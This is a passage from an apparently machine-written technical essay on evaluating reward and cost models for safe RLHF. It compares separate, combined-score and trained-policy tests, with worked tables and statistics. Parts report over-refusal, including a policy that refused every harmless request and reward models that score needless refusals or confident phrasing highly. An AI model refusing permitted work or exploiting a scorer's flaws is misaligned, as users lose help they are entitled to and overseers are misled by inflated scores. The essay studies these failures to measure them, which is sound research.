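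Pairs that differ in only one attribute make a stricter test. Suppose a reply gives the correct boiling point of water, and a tester changes only the number. The correctness head should score the new version much lower, and the verbosity head should give both versions about the same score. If the tester instead pads the correct reply with repetition, the verbosity score should rise and the correctness score should stay about the same. If the correctness score changes as much with the padding as with the wrong number, the correctness head is measuring something broader than correctness.

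A model can learn more than its name suggests. The safety model in *Llama 2* matched 71.7% of people's choices between summaries, where safety is seldom at issue, so it must have learned a good deal about general quality.

Zhang and colleagues' joint training experiments provide indirect evidence about heads. The table gives the accuracy of the attribute heads' average on three RewardBench categories, first when the heads were trained alone and then when they were trained with a ranking head.

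| Model size and source of ratings | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, UltraFeedback | 64.2 → 90.8 | 50.0 → 48.3 | 46.1 → 61.5 |
| 2 billion parameters, HelpSteer2 | 84.1 → 94.9 | 39.0 → 39.3 | 57.4 → 75.8 |
| 7 billion parameters, UltraFeedback | 95.5 → 97.8 | 65.1 → 61.0 | 68.6 → 86.4 |
| 7 billion parameters, HelpSteer2 | 71.8 → 94.4 | 60.1 → 61.8 | 54.3 → 83.6 |

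Joint training improved Chat and Safety scores in all four cases but barely changed Chat Hard scores. Chat Hard contains good-looking replies that answer the wrong instruction, so judging correctness better should help there. This suggests that the preference pairs moved the heads towards predicting what people like in general, and did less to improve how they score the separate qualities. However, a good correctness head may not show up in an average that includes poor heads.

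The smaller model's result with UltraFeedback is a good argument for matched tests. Without joint training, the average of its heads' scores got 50.6 on RewardBench overall and 50.2 on RM-Bench, another reward model benchmark, although the model had learned from 240,000 rated replies. The heads may have failed to learn the ratings, which would call for more or better training. Or they may have learned them well, but a plain average of those ratings is a poor guide to overall preference, which would call for different weights. Testing each head on new ratings of its own attribute would distinguish between these explanations.

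### The untested trade-off

The main objection to separate tests is that two models can both pass and still produce a bad policy. In the serial-killer example, both models can rank the two replies correctly by their own labels, but the policy may still learn to give either one, depending on the weight given to cost.

An experiment by Pandit and colleagues shows how much can depend on the combination of cost model and penalty. Their comparison with Safe RLHF had changed both, so they also trained policies with only one of the changes. Human evaluators then judged the policies' replies.

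| Cost model | Penalty for harm | Safe replies | Safe and helpful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's | Safe RLHF's moving λ | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF's | New fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New classifier | Safe RLHF's moving λ | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New classifier | New fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The new penalty alone added 6.3 percentage points to the share of safe replies, and the new classifier alone added 11.3. Together they added 29.6, well above the sum of 17.6. The combined gain also exceeded the sum of the separate gains on JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 adversarial prompts, where the share of safe replies rose from 57.0% to 67.5% with the penalty, 71.0% with the classifier and 91.5% with both. The classifier would get the same score on a matched test whichever penalty it was later paired with, so nobody could have predicted the difference from such a test.

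Defenders of matched tests can accept all this and reply that when a policy turns out badly, someone still has to find out why. In their work on Safe RLHF-V, Ji and colleagues often couldn't tell whether the policy had stopped improving because of flawed preference data, bad training settings or the constrained method itself. They also measured how accurate their reward and cost models were with different amounts of training data.

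| Preference data used | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model: ranking | 82.2% | 83.6% | 84.5% | 86.3% |
| Cost model: ranking | 54.5% | 76.6% | 79.3% | 80.4% |
| Cost model: safe or unsafe | 66.1% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

With 5,000 examples, the reward model was already good, but the cost model ranked harm barely better than chance. A developer who trained a policy with that pair might spend weeks adjusting λ when the solution was another 5,000 safety comparisons. Testing the combined score might well reveal a problem, but it would not show which model to retrain.

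## The view that the combined score should be tested

In Safe RLHF, the policy learns from a combined score, R − λC, which is the reward minus the weighted cost. In other pipelines, it learns from a weighted sum, a product, or whichever score a switch selects. On this view, a benchmark should test the score the policy learns from. It doesn't matter that the reward model alone prefers a full answer to a dangerous question if the combined score ranks the replies correctly, and good results for each model separately don't make up for a combined score that ranks them wrongly.

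The test needs pairs of replies with a label for the better reply overall. The tester scores both replies with every component, applies the rule from training, and counts a win if the better reply has the higher combined score S:

combined accuracy = (pairs in which S(better reply) > S(worse reply)) / (all pairs)

The rule has to match training in every detail, including the sign of the cost, any rescaling and the weights.

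### A worked example

Suppose a tester has four pairs of replies. Helpfulness should decide pairs 1 and 2, and harm should decide pairs 3 and 4. The scores are invented, λ is 1, and each cell lists the better reply's score first.

| Request | Better reply | Worse reply | Rewards | Costs | Combined scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove a wine stain | Clear steps | Vague advice | 3.0, 0.5 | −4.0, −4.5 | 7.0, 5.0 |
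| 2. Stop a computer program | Explanation | Refusal | 2.5, −1.0 | −3.0, −5.0 | 5.5, 4.0 |
| 3. Write a threatening letter | Refusal | The letter | 0.0, 2.0 | −3.0, 3.0 | 3.0, −1.0 |
| 4. Break into a house | Refusal | Instructions | −0.5, 2.5 | −3.5, 2.0 | 3.0, 0.5 |

Used alone, the reward model picks the better reply in pairs 1 and 2, and the cost model, which favours the reply with the lower cost, picks it in pairs 3 and 4. Each is right 50% of the time, the same as guessing, but the combined score picks the better reply in all four pairs.

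A fifth pair is about poisoning someone. The refusal has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of −1.0, and the full answer has a reward of 5.0 and a cost of 2.0. Both models are right by their own labels, and the cost of each reply is on the correct side of zero. But the combined scores are 1.5 for the refusal and 3.0 for the answer, so training would push the policy towards answering.

Standalone results limit how accurate a weighted sum can be. With positive weights, the sum is right whenever both components are right and wrong whenever both are wrong. On RewardBench's maths pairs, Beaver's reward model scored 8.7% and its cost model 46.5%, so their sum can't score above 55.2%, whatever the weights. On dangerous requests, they scored 3.0% and 99.0%, so the sum could score anywhere from 2% to 100%, and only testing the combination can narrow that range.

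### Conflict pairs

Let ΔR be the better reply's reward minus the worse reply's, and ΔC the same difference in cost. The combined score ranks the pair correctly when

ΔR − λ × ΔC > 0

If the better reply has both the higher reward and the lower cost, the combined score ranks it higher for any positive weight λ, whether 0.01 or 100. Such pairs can reveal a wrong sign, but they can't be used to check the size of the weight.

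The weight matters when the two scores rank the replies differently, as they do in all five pairs above. Sometimes they disagree only because one of the models is noisy. For example, the cost model scores the vague advice about the wine stain as slightly less harmful, although neither reply does any harm. For a benchmark, it is better to define a conflict pair by human labels, as one in which annotators found one reply more helpful and the other less harmful. The set of conflict pairs then stays the same whichever models are tested.

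How common conflicts are depends on the data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, counted them in two datasets. In HelpSteer, the predecessor of NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, 11.86% of pairs had a conflict among three attributes and 17.94% had one among all five. In BeaverTails, a set of safety-related questions from the Peking University team, helpfulness and harmlessness favoured different replies in 53.83% of pairs.

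A combined score that ranked conflict pairs at chance and every other pair correctly would have an accuracy of 94% on data like HelpSteer with three attributes and 73% on data like BeaverTails, although the weight would be no better than chance at settling conflicts in either case. Testers should therefore report accuracy on conflict pairs separately, and split it by whether helpfulness or harm should have decided the pair. In the five-pair example, λ = 1 and λ = 2 both give four correct rankings, but the errors differ. At λ = 1 the combined score wrongly ranks the instructions for poisoning higher, and at λ = 2 it wrongly ranks the refusal to explain how to stop a computer program higher.

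Li and colleagues also varied the share of conflict pairs in the training data for methods that learn directly from preferences. Policies got worse on both qualities as the share rose, but with fewer conflicts, changing the weights moved the policies over a narrower range of trade-offs. That fits the idea that conflict pairs hold most of the information about the trade-off, although the experiment concerned training rather than testing.

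### Where the overall labels come from

Testing the combined score requires an overall preference label as well as separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset with all three. Some of its 166,800 preference judgments rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately, others give a single overall choice, and annotators made both kinds of judgment on a shared set of pairs. A tester can use the separate labels to find pairs where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, and the overall label to check whether the combined score favors the reply that people preferred. The paper also reports that ordering replies by its reward and cost models closely matched human judgments, but this was a partial order, so it need not rank replies on which the two models disagree.

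Dai and colleagues distrusted the overall label, and their annotators agreed on it for only 61.65% of pairs. By the rough calculation used earlier for the separate labels, the best possible accuracy is about 74%, compared with 81% for helpfulness and 79% for harm. This is a serious objection to testing the combined score, because people probably disagree most on conflict pairs. If five people labelled each pair and the majority decided, the best possible accuracy would rise to about 89% by the same calculation.

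The overall label can also come from a rule. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) describes a rule used to build training data for a comparison method. If both replies are safe, the more helpful one wins, and if only one is safe, the safe one wins. This gives consistent labels, but the test measures agreement with the rule rather than with people's overall preferences.

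The rule also needs a suitable mix of pairs. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini judged even the preferred reply unsafe in 82.2% of 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, where annotators marked the safer reply even if both were unsafe. The rule doesn't cover pairs of unsafe replies. Filtering left 6,962 pairs with a safe preferred reply and an unsafe alternative, which is enough for a test. But harm decides all of these pairs, so a good cost model with a very large λ would pass easily. The tester has to add pairs of safe replies that differ in helpfulness.

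The wording of the guidelines also affects the number of conflicts. *BeaverTails* (2023) told annotators that a reply with advice, facts or legal grounds is safer than a flat refusal. A refusal that offers useful help can therefore beat a flat refusal on both labels, in which case the pair is not a conflict.

### Testing over the range of λ

When training combines reward and cost in a fixed weighted sum, the tester uses the same weights. Constrained training has no single weight to use, because the weight on cost, λ, changes during training. In Safe RLHF's three rounds, λ started at 1, 0.5 and 1 and then moved with the policy's average cost, so a test at the starting value describes the combined score only at the start of that round.

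Each conflict pair has a break-even weight, λ = ΔR / ΔC, at which its two replies tie. The poisoning pair breaks even at 1.5, and the refusal wins at higher weights. The computer program pair breaks even at 1.75, and the explanation wins at lower weights. The table shows the results for all five pairs as λ changes.

| λ | Correct | Requests ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 of 5 | Letter, break-in, poisoning |
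| 0.5 | 3 of 5 | Break-in, poisoning |
| 1 | 4 of 5 | Poisoning |
| 1.6 | 5 of 5 | None |
| 2 | 4 of 5 | Computer program |
| 6 | 3 of 5 | Wine stain, computer program |

All five rankings are correct only between 1.5 and 1.75. If a training run moved from 0.5 to 2, a result from any single point would misrepresent the run.

A better procedure is to record λ at every update and compute combined accuracy at its lowest, highest and final values, and at several values in between. This takes little extra computation, because the reward and cost models score each reply only once and those scores can be recombined for each λ. The tester can also calculate, for each pair, the share of updates at which the combined score favoured the wrong reply. An error limited to the first few updates matters less than one that remained at the end. The results should list accuracy at the final λ separately, since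 that value set the trade-off when training stopped.

Before the first run, nobody knows what range λ will cover. A developer can borrow the range from an earlier round, do a short trial run, or search for the λ that meets the cost budget on a small set of sampled replies, as LARA does. Even without any of these, results over a wide range of λ are useful. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) similarly reports results for trained policies on BeaverTails at five weights from 0.2 to 0.8.

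Constrained training adds a further difficulty. It adjusts λ to meet a limit on average cost, so λ won't necessarily settle at the value that best matches people's overall preferences. Suppose combined accuracy is highest when λ is 1.6, but training ends with λ at 0.5. The reward and cost models and the training may all have worked as intended, and the cost limit may have been looser than the annotators' preferences implied. In that case, the developer would have to reconsider the limit or decide that the annotators had been too cautious.

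### Weights tuned on the benchmark

Weights chosen for their accuracy on a benchmark tend to look better there than elsewhere. HelpSteer2 is probably an example. Wang and colleagues don't say which data they used to choose the weights behind their published RewardBench scores, but the most likely candidate is RewardBench itself, since they used its prompts to choose the sum for policy training.

The gain from fitting individual test pairs by chance was probably small, perhaps less than a percentage point. Multiplying all five weights by the same positive number changes no ranking, so the search had only four free parameters to fit to 2,985 pairs. Fitting the weights to features of the benchmark as a whole could have raised the score more. For instance, in at least one RewardBench subset the better and worse replies have almost the same average length, so the best verbosity weight there may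 not be the best for ordinary prompts.

Even a small gain can matter at the top of a leaderboard. NVIDIA's larger model scored 92.0, ahead of ArmoRM at 90.8, in a comparison that left out RewardBench's older test sets. Wang and colleagues give reasons for leaving them out, including that some rivals had trained on data from the same sources. With those sets included at their usual half weight, NVIDIA's model scores 89.3 and ArmoRM scores 89.0.

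The remedy is to choose the weights on some prompts and report accuracy on others. Pairs that share a prompt should stay on the same side of the split. The problem doesn't arise for a model trained on helpfulness alone, like the one Wang and colleagues built later, because it has no attribute weights to tune.

### How OpenAI tested Rule Based Rewards

The clearest published example of a combined test is OpenAI's work on Rule Based Rewards, which add weighted rule scores to a helpful-only reward. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights on one set of prompts, then checked the total reward on held-out prompts before any reinforcement learning, so they could still add features or change the fitting method if the test went badly.

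For each prompt, the researchers compared the ideal reply with each of the three others and counted an error whenever the other reply had the higher total reward. They ignored how those three ranked against each other. Adding the rules to the helpful-only model greatly reduced errors for every type of prompt.

They repeated the test with four sizes of grader, the language model that judges the rules' statements.

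| | Smallest grader | Small | Medium | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements judged correctly | 43.8% | 68.1% | 74.8% | 93.6% |
| Errors when the policy should refuse firmly | 5.2% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Errors when it should decline with sympathy | 23.2% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Errors when it should answer | 32.7% | 17.3% | 5.4% | 1.5% |

The small grader shows why a combined test can be worth doing. It misjudged almost a third of the statements, so a test of the grader alone would probably have ruled it out. Yet the total reward was wrong in fewer than 1% of comparisons on requests that called for a firm refusal. The grader recognized refusals and forbidden content more than 90% of the time, and the fitted weights could give those statements more influence. It was much worse at recognizing a complete answer (62%), which may explain the total reward's 17.3% error rate on requests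 that the policy should answer.

These errors partly predicted what the policies did. The last row is consistent with the higher over-refusal of policies trained with smaller graders. But while the errors in the table fell steadily as grader size increased, the style of firm refusals was good with the smallest grader, worse with the middle sizes and good again with the largest.

Two features of the test make the results look somewhat better than they should. The researchers used their own rules to check that the generated replies had the intended faults, so the test replies were not independent of the system under test. They also chose the penalty on large weights by looking at the error rate on the test set. That choice is unlikely to have changed the results much, since there were about 20 weights per type of prompt.

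Fitting the weights seems to have been worthwhile. The researchers also tried weights set by hand, from +1 for an ideal reply to −1 for forbidden content, and the same weights multiplied by ten. Policies trained with the hand-set weights generally over-refused more than those trained with the fitted weights, though some were safer. Only about 300 prompts per category were needed to fit the weights with a low error rate.

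### Offline ensembles

RewardBench comes with a tool that AI2 describes as an offline way to approximate the use of several reward models in one system. It works on models that already have RewardBench results, so a developer can try different groups of published models with little compute. But the command in AI2's documentation takes only the models' names. It has no setting for λ, the sign of a cost or a switch like Llama 2's, and the documentation doesn't explain how the tool combines scores. Anyone who wanted to test the two Beaver models this way would need to check the code first. AI2's tool for models that give written verdicts requires an odd number of them, presumably because they vote, so it can't take a pair.

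An ensemble also differs in purpose, because its members are usually meant to predict the same thing, and averaging them reduces the effect of their individual errors. A reward model and a cost model are meant to favor different responses in a conflict pair, and the weight determines which response gets the higher combined score.

A plain average contains a weight too, even if nobody chose it. *CSPF* (2026), which uses a standard ensemble as a baseline, averages the models' scores after normalizing them. If normalizing means dividing each score by its standard deviation, the average of a reward and a negated cost ranks replies to one prompt exactly as R − λC does, with

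λ = standard deviation of rewards / standard deviation of costs

If rewards typically vary by 3 and costs by 6, λ is 0.5. In the five-pair example, that value would rank the requests about the break-in and the poisoning wrongly. The result would reflect the spread of scores in some dataset rather than the trade-off in training.

### What fixed pairs can miss

The main objection to a combined test is that the policy will produce replies unlike those in the test set. Training pushes the policy toward any reply that earns a high combined score, including kinds that no one thought to test. A combined score could rank every test pair correctly and still be highest for an absurd reply.

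Mu and colleagues had a version of this problem with the reward model they trained on human safety labels for comparison. The first policy they trained with it refused every harmless request in their evaluation. Only about a third of the harmless prompts in the safety data came with a refusal marked as bad, so the reward model learned to score needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The researchers discovered this only after the training run.

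Defenders of combined tests can point out that the check that confirmed the fault needed no training. It compared the average scores of answers and refusals on harmless prompts, and the researchers could have run it beforehand. But they would have needed to think of testing refusals, and test pairs drawn from the same data would have had the same gap. Accuracy alone might also have missed the fault, since the refusals scored almost as high as the answers but not necessarily higher.

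The test is better at catching mistakes in the rule. If someone forgets the minus sign in the five-pair example and uses R + λC, the harmful reply wins in pairs 3 to 5 at every positive λ, because both terms are now higher for that reply. Errors at every weight on all the pairs that harm should decide suggest a wrong sign, while errors that disappear as λ rises suggest that the weight was too low. A developer can find either mistake by scoring a few hundred pairs, before paying for a training run. But the developer has to train a policy, collect its replies and have people judge them to learn about replies that only training would produce.

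## The view that the trained policy should be tested

Users of a chat system see the policy's replies but not the rewards or costs behind them. On this view, a reward model and a cost model are only as good as the policy they are used to train, so an evaluation should train a policy with them and judge its replies. This also tests what evaluations of the two models alone leave out, including the weight on harm as it changes during training, the learning algorithm, and replies that nobody thought to put in a benchmark.

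Dai and colleagues took this approach for Safe RLHF. They argued that traditional benchmarks often fail to measure how well a model matches human values, and preferred to judge its replies to specific prompts. They knew of no test set that covered both helpfulness and safety, so they built one. It combined prompts written for 14 categories of harm, prompts from public datasets kept out of training, and a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks.

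### Measuring two goals at once

Separate rates for safety and helpfulness don't show how often a policy achieves both in the same reply. Suppose two policies each answer 100 prompts, and each gives 80 safe replies and 80 helpful ones. The first policy's safe replies are also its helpful ones, so 80 replies are both. The second policy gives 20 helpful but unsafe answers to dangerous requests and 20 useless refusals of harmless ones, so only 60 replies are both.

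This share depends on the mix of prompts. If a test set has 80 harmful requests and 20 harmless ones, and the judges accept a polite refusal as a helpful response to a harmful request, a policy that refuses everything scores 80%. Over-refusal should therefore be measured separately, as the share of harmless prompts that the policy refuses. The harmless prompts should include many that contain alarming words.

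Two methods are easiest to compare when their policies are about equal on one of the goals. Ji and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare policies that handle images with LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model they were trained from. On the researchers' own test set, a policy trained with Safe RLHF-V won 57.9% of the safety comparisons, and one trained with RLHF-V, an older method for reducing false statements about images, won 56.2%. On helpfulness, the Safe RLHF-V policy won 77.0% and the RLHF-V policy won 11.0%. Since the two were nearly equal on safety, the difference in helpfulness favors Safe RLHF-V, although RLHF-V was never meant as a safety method.

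The numbers in this example are invented, and real results seldom match so neatly. A tester can instead train each method under several limits on harm and plot its trade-off curve.

| Limit on harm | Method A: helpful | Method A: safe | Method B: helpful | Method B: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 98% | 55% | 96% |
| Medium | 60% | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| Loose | 80% | 80% | 75% | 70% |

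Harm can be compared at matched helpfulness, for example where 70% of replies are helpful. Method B's medium policy produces 10% harmful replies at that level. Method A has no policy at 70%, but choosing at random between its medium and loose policies for each prompt would average 70% helpful and 12.5% harmful replies. At 55% helpful, Method A does better, with 3.5% harmful replies compared with 4% for Method B.

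Hypervolume reduces each curve to one number. It is the area of all the combinations of helpfulness and safety that at least one of a method's policies equals or beats, measured from a reference point that stands for the worst acceptable result. With the reference point at 40% helpful and 60% safe, the areas are

A: (10 × 38) + (10 × 35) + (20 × 20) = 1,130

B: (15 × 36) + (15 × 30) + (5 × 10) = 1,040

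In each bracket, the first number is the gain in helpfulness over the previous policy, or over the reference point for the first policy. The second is how far the policy's safety exceeds 60%. Method A has the larger area, but much of it comes from the loose policy, which gives a harmful reply one time in five. If the developer requires at least 80% safety, the areas become 330 for A and 390 for B, so B has the larger area. The reference point is a judgment about what is acceptable, so the tester should choose it before seeing the results and publish the whole curve along with the area.

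### Why average cost misleads

Average cost is not enough to measure a policy's safety, though many of the methods that descend from Safe RLHF limit it. These three invented policies each wrote 100 replies, and a correct cost model gave every harmful reply a positive cost.

| Policy | Costs | Average cost | Meets a limit of zero | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 at −2, 10 at +10 | −0.8 | Yes | 10% |
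| 2 | 100 at −0.8 | −0.8 | Yes | 0% |
| 3 | 98 at −0.1, 2 at +10 | +0.1 | No | 2% |

Policies 1 and 2 have the same average, but one of them gives harmful replies a tenth of the time. Policy 3 exceeds the limit even though it gives only a fifth as many harmful replies as Policy 1.

When the limit applies to average cost, very safe replies can offset harmful ones. If the cost model scores safe replies at −2 and harmful ones at +10, a policy can meet a limit of zero with up to 2/12 of its replies harmful, or about 17%. If the policy learns to write refusals that score −3, the limit allows 3/13, or about 23%. Users gain little from the safer refusals, but the policy can now give more harmful replies and still meet the limit.

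A test report should give the share of harmful replies. RAD and HC-RLHF, successors to Safe RLHF, address related problems during training, but neither directly measures this share, because RAD constrains the spread of costs and HC-RLHF bounds their average. Listing severe harm separately also helps, because the share alone counts a rude remark and a recipe for poison equally.

### A confidence bound on the harmful share

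A share measured on 100 replies is only an estimate. To allow for bad luck in the sample, a tester can report an upper bound, a value that the true share will exceed only rarely. The Wilson bound is a common choice:

upper bound = [p + z²/(2n) + z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is the number of replies, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. For Policy 1, p is 0.10 and n is 100:

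- z²/(2n) = 0.0135
- the square root is 0.0311, and multiplying it by z gives 0.0512
- the upper bound is (0.10 + 0.0135 + 0.0512) / 1.0271 = 0.160

The tester can say with roughly 95% confidence that at most 16% of the policy's replies are harmful. If 100 out of 1,000 replies were harmful, the observed share would still be 10%, but the bound would fall to 11.7%.

Finding no harmful replies does not prove a policy safe either. If 3% of a policy's replies were harmful, a sample of 100 would contain none of them about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the share is below 1%, a tester needs 299 replies, none of them harmful.

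These calculations assume independent replies to prompts that represent the policy's intended use. Ten replies to one prompt provide less evidence than one reply to each of ten prompts. The bound also does not account for harm that a judge overlooks.

### When scoring models become judges

Human ratings are the usual standard for judging how harmful or helpful a policy's replies are, but Dai and colleagues considered it impractical to rely on them alone. For quick comparisons between policies, they used their unified reward and cost models, which were trained on data from all three rounds. The unified cost model scored about half of the replies from the starting model, Alpaca-7B, as safe (below zero) and half as unsafe (above zero), which fits the human labels. The first round of training moved costs towards the safe side, and the second left fewer replies with costs above zero. In the third,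 rewards rose while most replies stayed on the safe side. Human judges also found the final policy much less harmful than Alpaca-7B.

The unified models seem to have worked as judges of the policies they were built for, but they were not fully independent because they learned from some of the same labels as the models that trained those policies.

The Peking University team then released the unified models, and other researchers used them separately from Safe RLHF. Chittepu and colleagues used them to judge replies chosen by LARA, their method for applying the trade-off without training the policy. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used them to train a policy. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) trained new reward and cost models on Safe RLHF's labels. The table shows which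 scores the researchers used to train the policies or choose the replies in each case, and which scores they reported.

| Work | Scores used for training or selection | Scores or judges in the results |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Reward and cost models from each round | Unified models, GPT-4, people |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Their own models, trained on BeaverTails | Unified models, GPT-4o-mini |
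| Liu and colleagues | Unified models | The same unified models |
| Li and colleagues, language experiment | Their own models, trained on Safe RLHF's labels | Gemini 2.5 Flash, and reward and cost models that the paper does not identify |
| Li and colleagues, robot experiments | A cost model learned from comparisons and safety labels | The simulator's true cost |

Liu and colleagues have the most direct overlap. They trained Pythia-70m, a very small language model, with the unified models as its reward and cost. At each step they also calculated the training objective on a separate batch of prompts, with the same two models as scorers. The objective, which training tries to lower, was

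−(average reward) + λ × (average cost − limit)

The curve fell and then levelled off, and the researchers concluded that their algorithm converges. This is a fair use of the scores, because the experiment was about convergence and they did not claim to have shown that the policy was safe.

The same curve would be poor evidence of safety. Suppose that λ is 3, the cost limit is zero, the average reward is 2 and the average cost is 1, so the objective is 1. If the reward rises to 4 and the cost stays at 1, the objective falls to −1, even though the policy still exceeds the limit. Separate curves for reward and cost would reveal this, but both would still come from the models that the policy was trained to score well on.

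Evaluating a trained policy with the same reward model that trained it is circular. For example, one reply might deserve a helpfulness score of 5 and get 5, while another deserves 3 but gets 6 because the reward model overrates confident phrases. Training favours the second reply, so the reward model's score rises from 5 to 6 while the actual quality falls from 5 to 3. Testing on new prompts doesn't solve this, because the reward model overrates confident phrases there too. A second judge helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes.

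Robot experiments by Li and colleagues show that a learned cost can be far from the true cost. In one task, a simulated robot had to reach a target while avoiding obstacles, with a limit of 20 collisions per episode. The researchers adapted Safe RLHF's way of learning costs to this task and set the limit on the learned cost at zero. After training, the average learned cost was 0.12, so the policy appeared to be almost at the limit, but the simulator counted 26.97 collisions per episode. In two harder tasks, the true costs were 41.85 against a limit of 35 and 50.78 against a limit of 40, again with learned costs near zero. The cost model for the first task was 85% accurate, and Li and colleagues attribute the gap to its underestimating the cost of the worst runs.

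Harm in a conversation can't be counted the way a simulator counts collisions. The nearest equivalents are human ratings and judges trained on different data. In their language experiment, Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare replies, which provides a check from outside the Safe RLHF project. Gemini gave their method a win rate of 82.1% for harmlessness, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF. The average costs were almost the same, at −3.03 and −2.97, so the win rates and costs evidently measure different things. The paper doesn't say whether the costs came from the cost models used in training, which makes them harder to interpret.

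### Choosing a separate judge

A general-purpose language model isn't necessarily a better judge than the unified models. In the LARA experiments, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness mostly rose and fell together, while the unified models' two scores were almost uncorrelated. Chittepu and colleagues therefore recommend using the unified models to measure the trade-off and GPT as a secondary check on overall quality. They argue that a judge that merges the two qualities can't detect when a method trades one for the other.

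That is a good reason to distrust GPT-4o-mini's flat ratings, but not enough reason to trust the unified models. A low correlation between two scores doesn't show that either is right, since two sets of random numbers would also have a correlation near zero. The judges are also closely related to the models that selected the replies. Dai and colleagues took their annotation method from BeaverTails, the dataset on which Chittepu and colleagues trained their scorers. If annotators on both projects tended to overlook the same kind of harm, the selecting models and the judges could all have learned to overlook it.

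Human ratings of a small sample can correct an automatic judge's estimates. Suppose a judge flags 120 of 2,000 replies as harmful. People check all 120 and confirm 108. They also check 200 of the 1,880 unflagged replies, chosen at random, and find that four (2%) are harmful. About 38 of the unflagged replies are then probably harmful, so the estimated total is 146, or 7.3% of all replies instead of the judge's 6%.

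The four missed replies are too few for a precise estimate. The Wilson upper bound for four out of 200 is 4.4%, which would mean as many as 82 missed replies and a total of 9.5%. Having people check more of the unflagged replies would tighten the bound, since most of the uncertainty is there.

### The price of a policy test

Critics of policy tests object first to the expense. Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers earned an estimated $7.02 to $9.09 an hour. If three people at that wage each spent two minutes on each of 1,000 replies, they would earn a total of $700 to $900, which is affordable for one policy. But comparing two methods at five limits, with three training runs for each combination, involves 30 policies. Wages would then exceed $20,000, and the developer would also have to pay for the 30 training runs. A benchmark for scoring models needs no training run and can reuse its labels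 for every new model.

Best-of-N is the obvious way to save money. A tester uses the combined score to pick from the starting model's replies, and independent judges rate the picks. To compare two pairs of reward and cost models, the tester can apply both pairs to the same samples. Chittepu and colleagues used Best-of-N to plot average reward and cost over a range of λ for two models with three billion parameters. They repeated the cost-limit check with an eight-billion-parameter model and found the same pattern.

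Methods that steer the text word by word also avoid training, but they are a worse substitute for it than best-of-N. Chittepu and colleagues tested three, and the unified models scored the replies from all of them as less helpful than the starting model's. One of them, ARGS, applies a reward model trained on complete replies to unfinished ones, so a bad result could come from this mismatch even if the reward model would do well in ordinary training. Best-of-N avoids the mismatch because it gives the scoring models complete replies, as in their own training.

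The main limitation of best-of-n sampling is that it can only select replies that the starting model wrote. If only 5% of the starting model's replies to a dangerous request are refusals with useful advice, 16 samples will include at least one such refusal 56% of the time. Otherwise, even perfect reward and cost models have to select a worse reply. Reinforcement learning could make such refusals common.

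The same limitation can hide faults. If an absurd reply would get an enormous combined score but the starting model writes it once in a million attempts, 16 samples will almost never include it. Training can move towards it in small steps. Raising N helps only slowly, because the drift from the starting model is at most

ln N − (N − 1)/N

which is 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. A bad result with Best-of-N is therefore a useful warning about a pair of scoring models, provided that the samples included better replies. A good result is less informative, since a long training run may go much further from the starting model.

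### The training recipe and the source of a failure

A policy's quality also depends on how the developer trained it. Ji and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text, with λ fixed at different values. The results changed sharply with the value, and at the extremes the policy produced gibberish. When λ could adapt during training, the policy won about 70% of comparisons on both helpfulness and safety, whatever value λ started from. Someone who judged the reward and cost models by a single policy could have called them useless or good, depending on how λ was set.

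This is hardly a drawback for a developer who has already chosen a recipe and needs to know how the scoring models perform with it. It matters more for a public ranking, whose readers will train in different ways. Its organizers would have to fix the recipe, repeat each run with several random seeds, and try at least one other recipe to see whether the order of the models changes.

Finally, developers can't tell from a bad policy which part of the pipeline was at fault. Ji and colleagues had this problem when their training stalled. Developers can replace one part at a time, as Pandit and colleagues did with the cost model and the penalty, but each replacement requires another training run.

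An easier first step is to look up the costs of the replies that human judges marked as harmful. This works if the cost model has a meaningful zero point, with positive costs for harmful replies and negative costs for safe ones. Suppose people find 40 harmful replies, and 30 of them have negative costs. The cost model misclassified those 30 as safe, so no limit or weight would have reliably trained the policy to avoid them, and the developer should collect more labels for that kind of harm. The other ten have positive costs, so the cost model classified them correctly, but the policy still produced them. Their rewards may have outweighed the penalty, very safe replies elsewhere may have kept the average cost under the limit, or training may have stopped too early. For those ten, the developer should check the weight, the limit and the training run before retraining the cost model.

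## Whether ranking accuracy is enough when scores are added or compared with a limit

Looking up the costs of harmful replies only helps if the cost model's zero point is right, and pairwise accuracy can't show whether it is. Whether ranking accuracy is enough is the first question that divides the four views. Those who test each model on its own task mostly count correctly ranked pairs, because they assume that better ranking gives the policy better guidance. Those who test the combined score or the trained policy reply that training adds one score to another or compares a score's average with a limit, and that both operations depend on the size of the scores.

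### What a ranking test leaves open

Lambert writes the Bradley-Terry loss as log(1 + exp(−Δ)), where Δ is the chosen reply's score minus the rejected reply's. If a developer adds some number c(x) to the score of every reply to prompt x, the number cancels:

[r(A) + c(x)] − [r(B) + c(x)] = r(A) − r(B)

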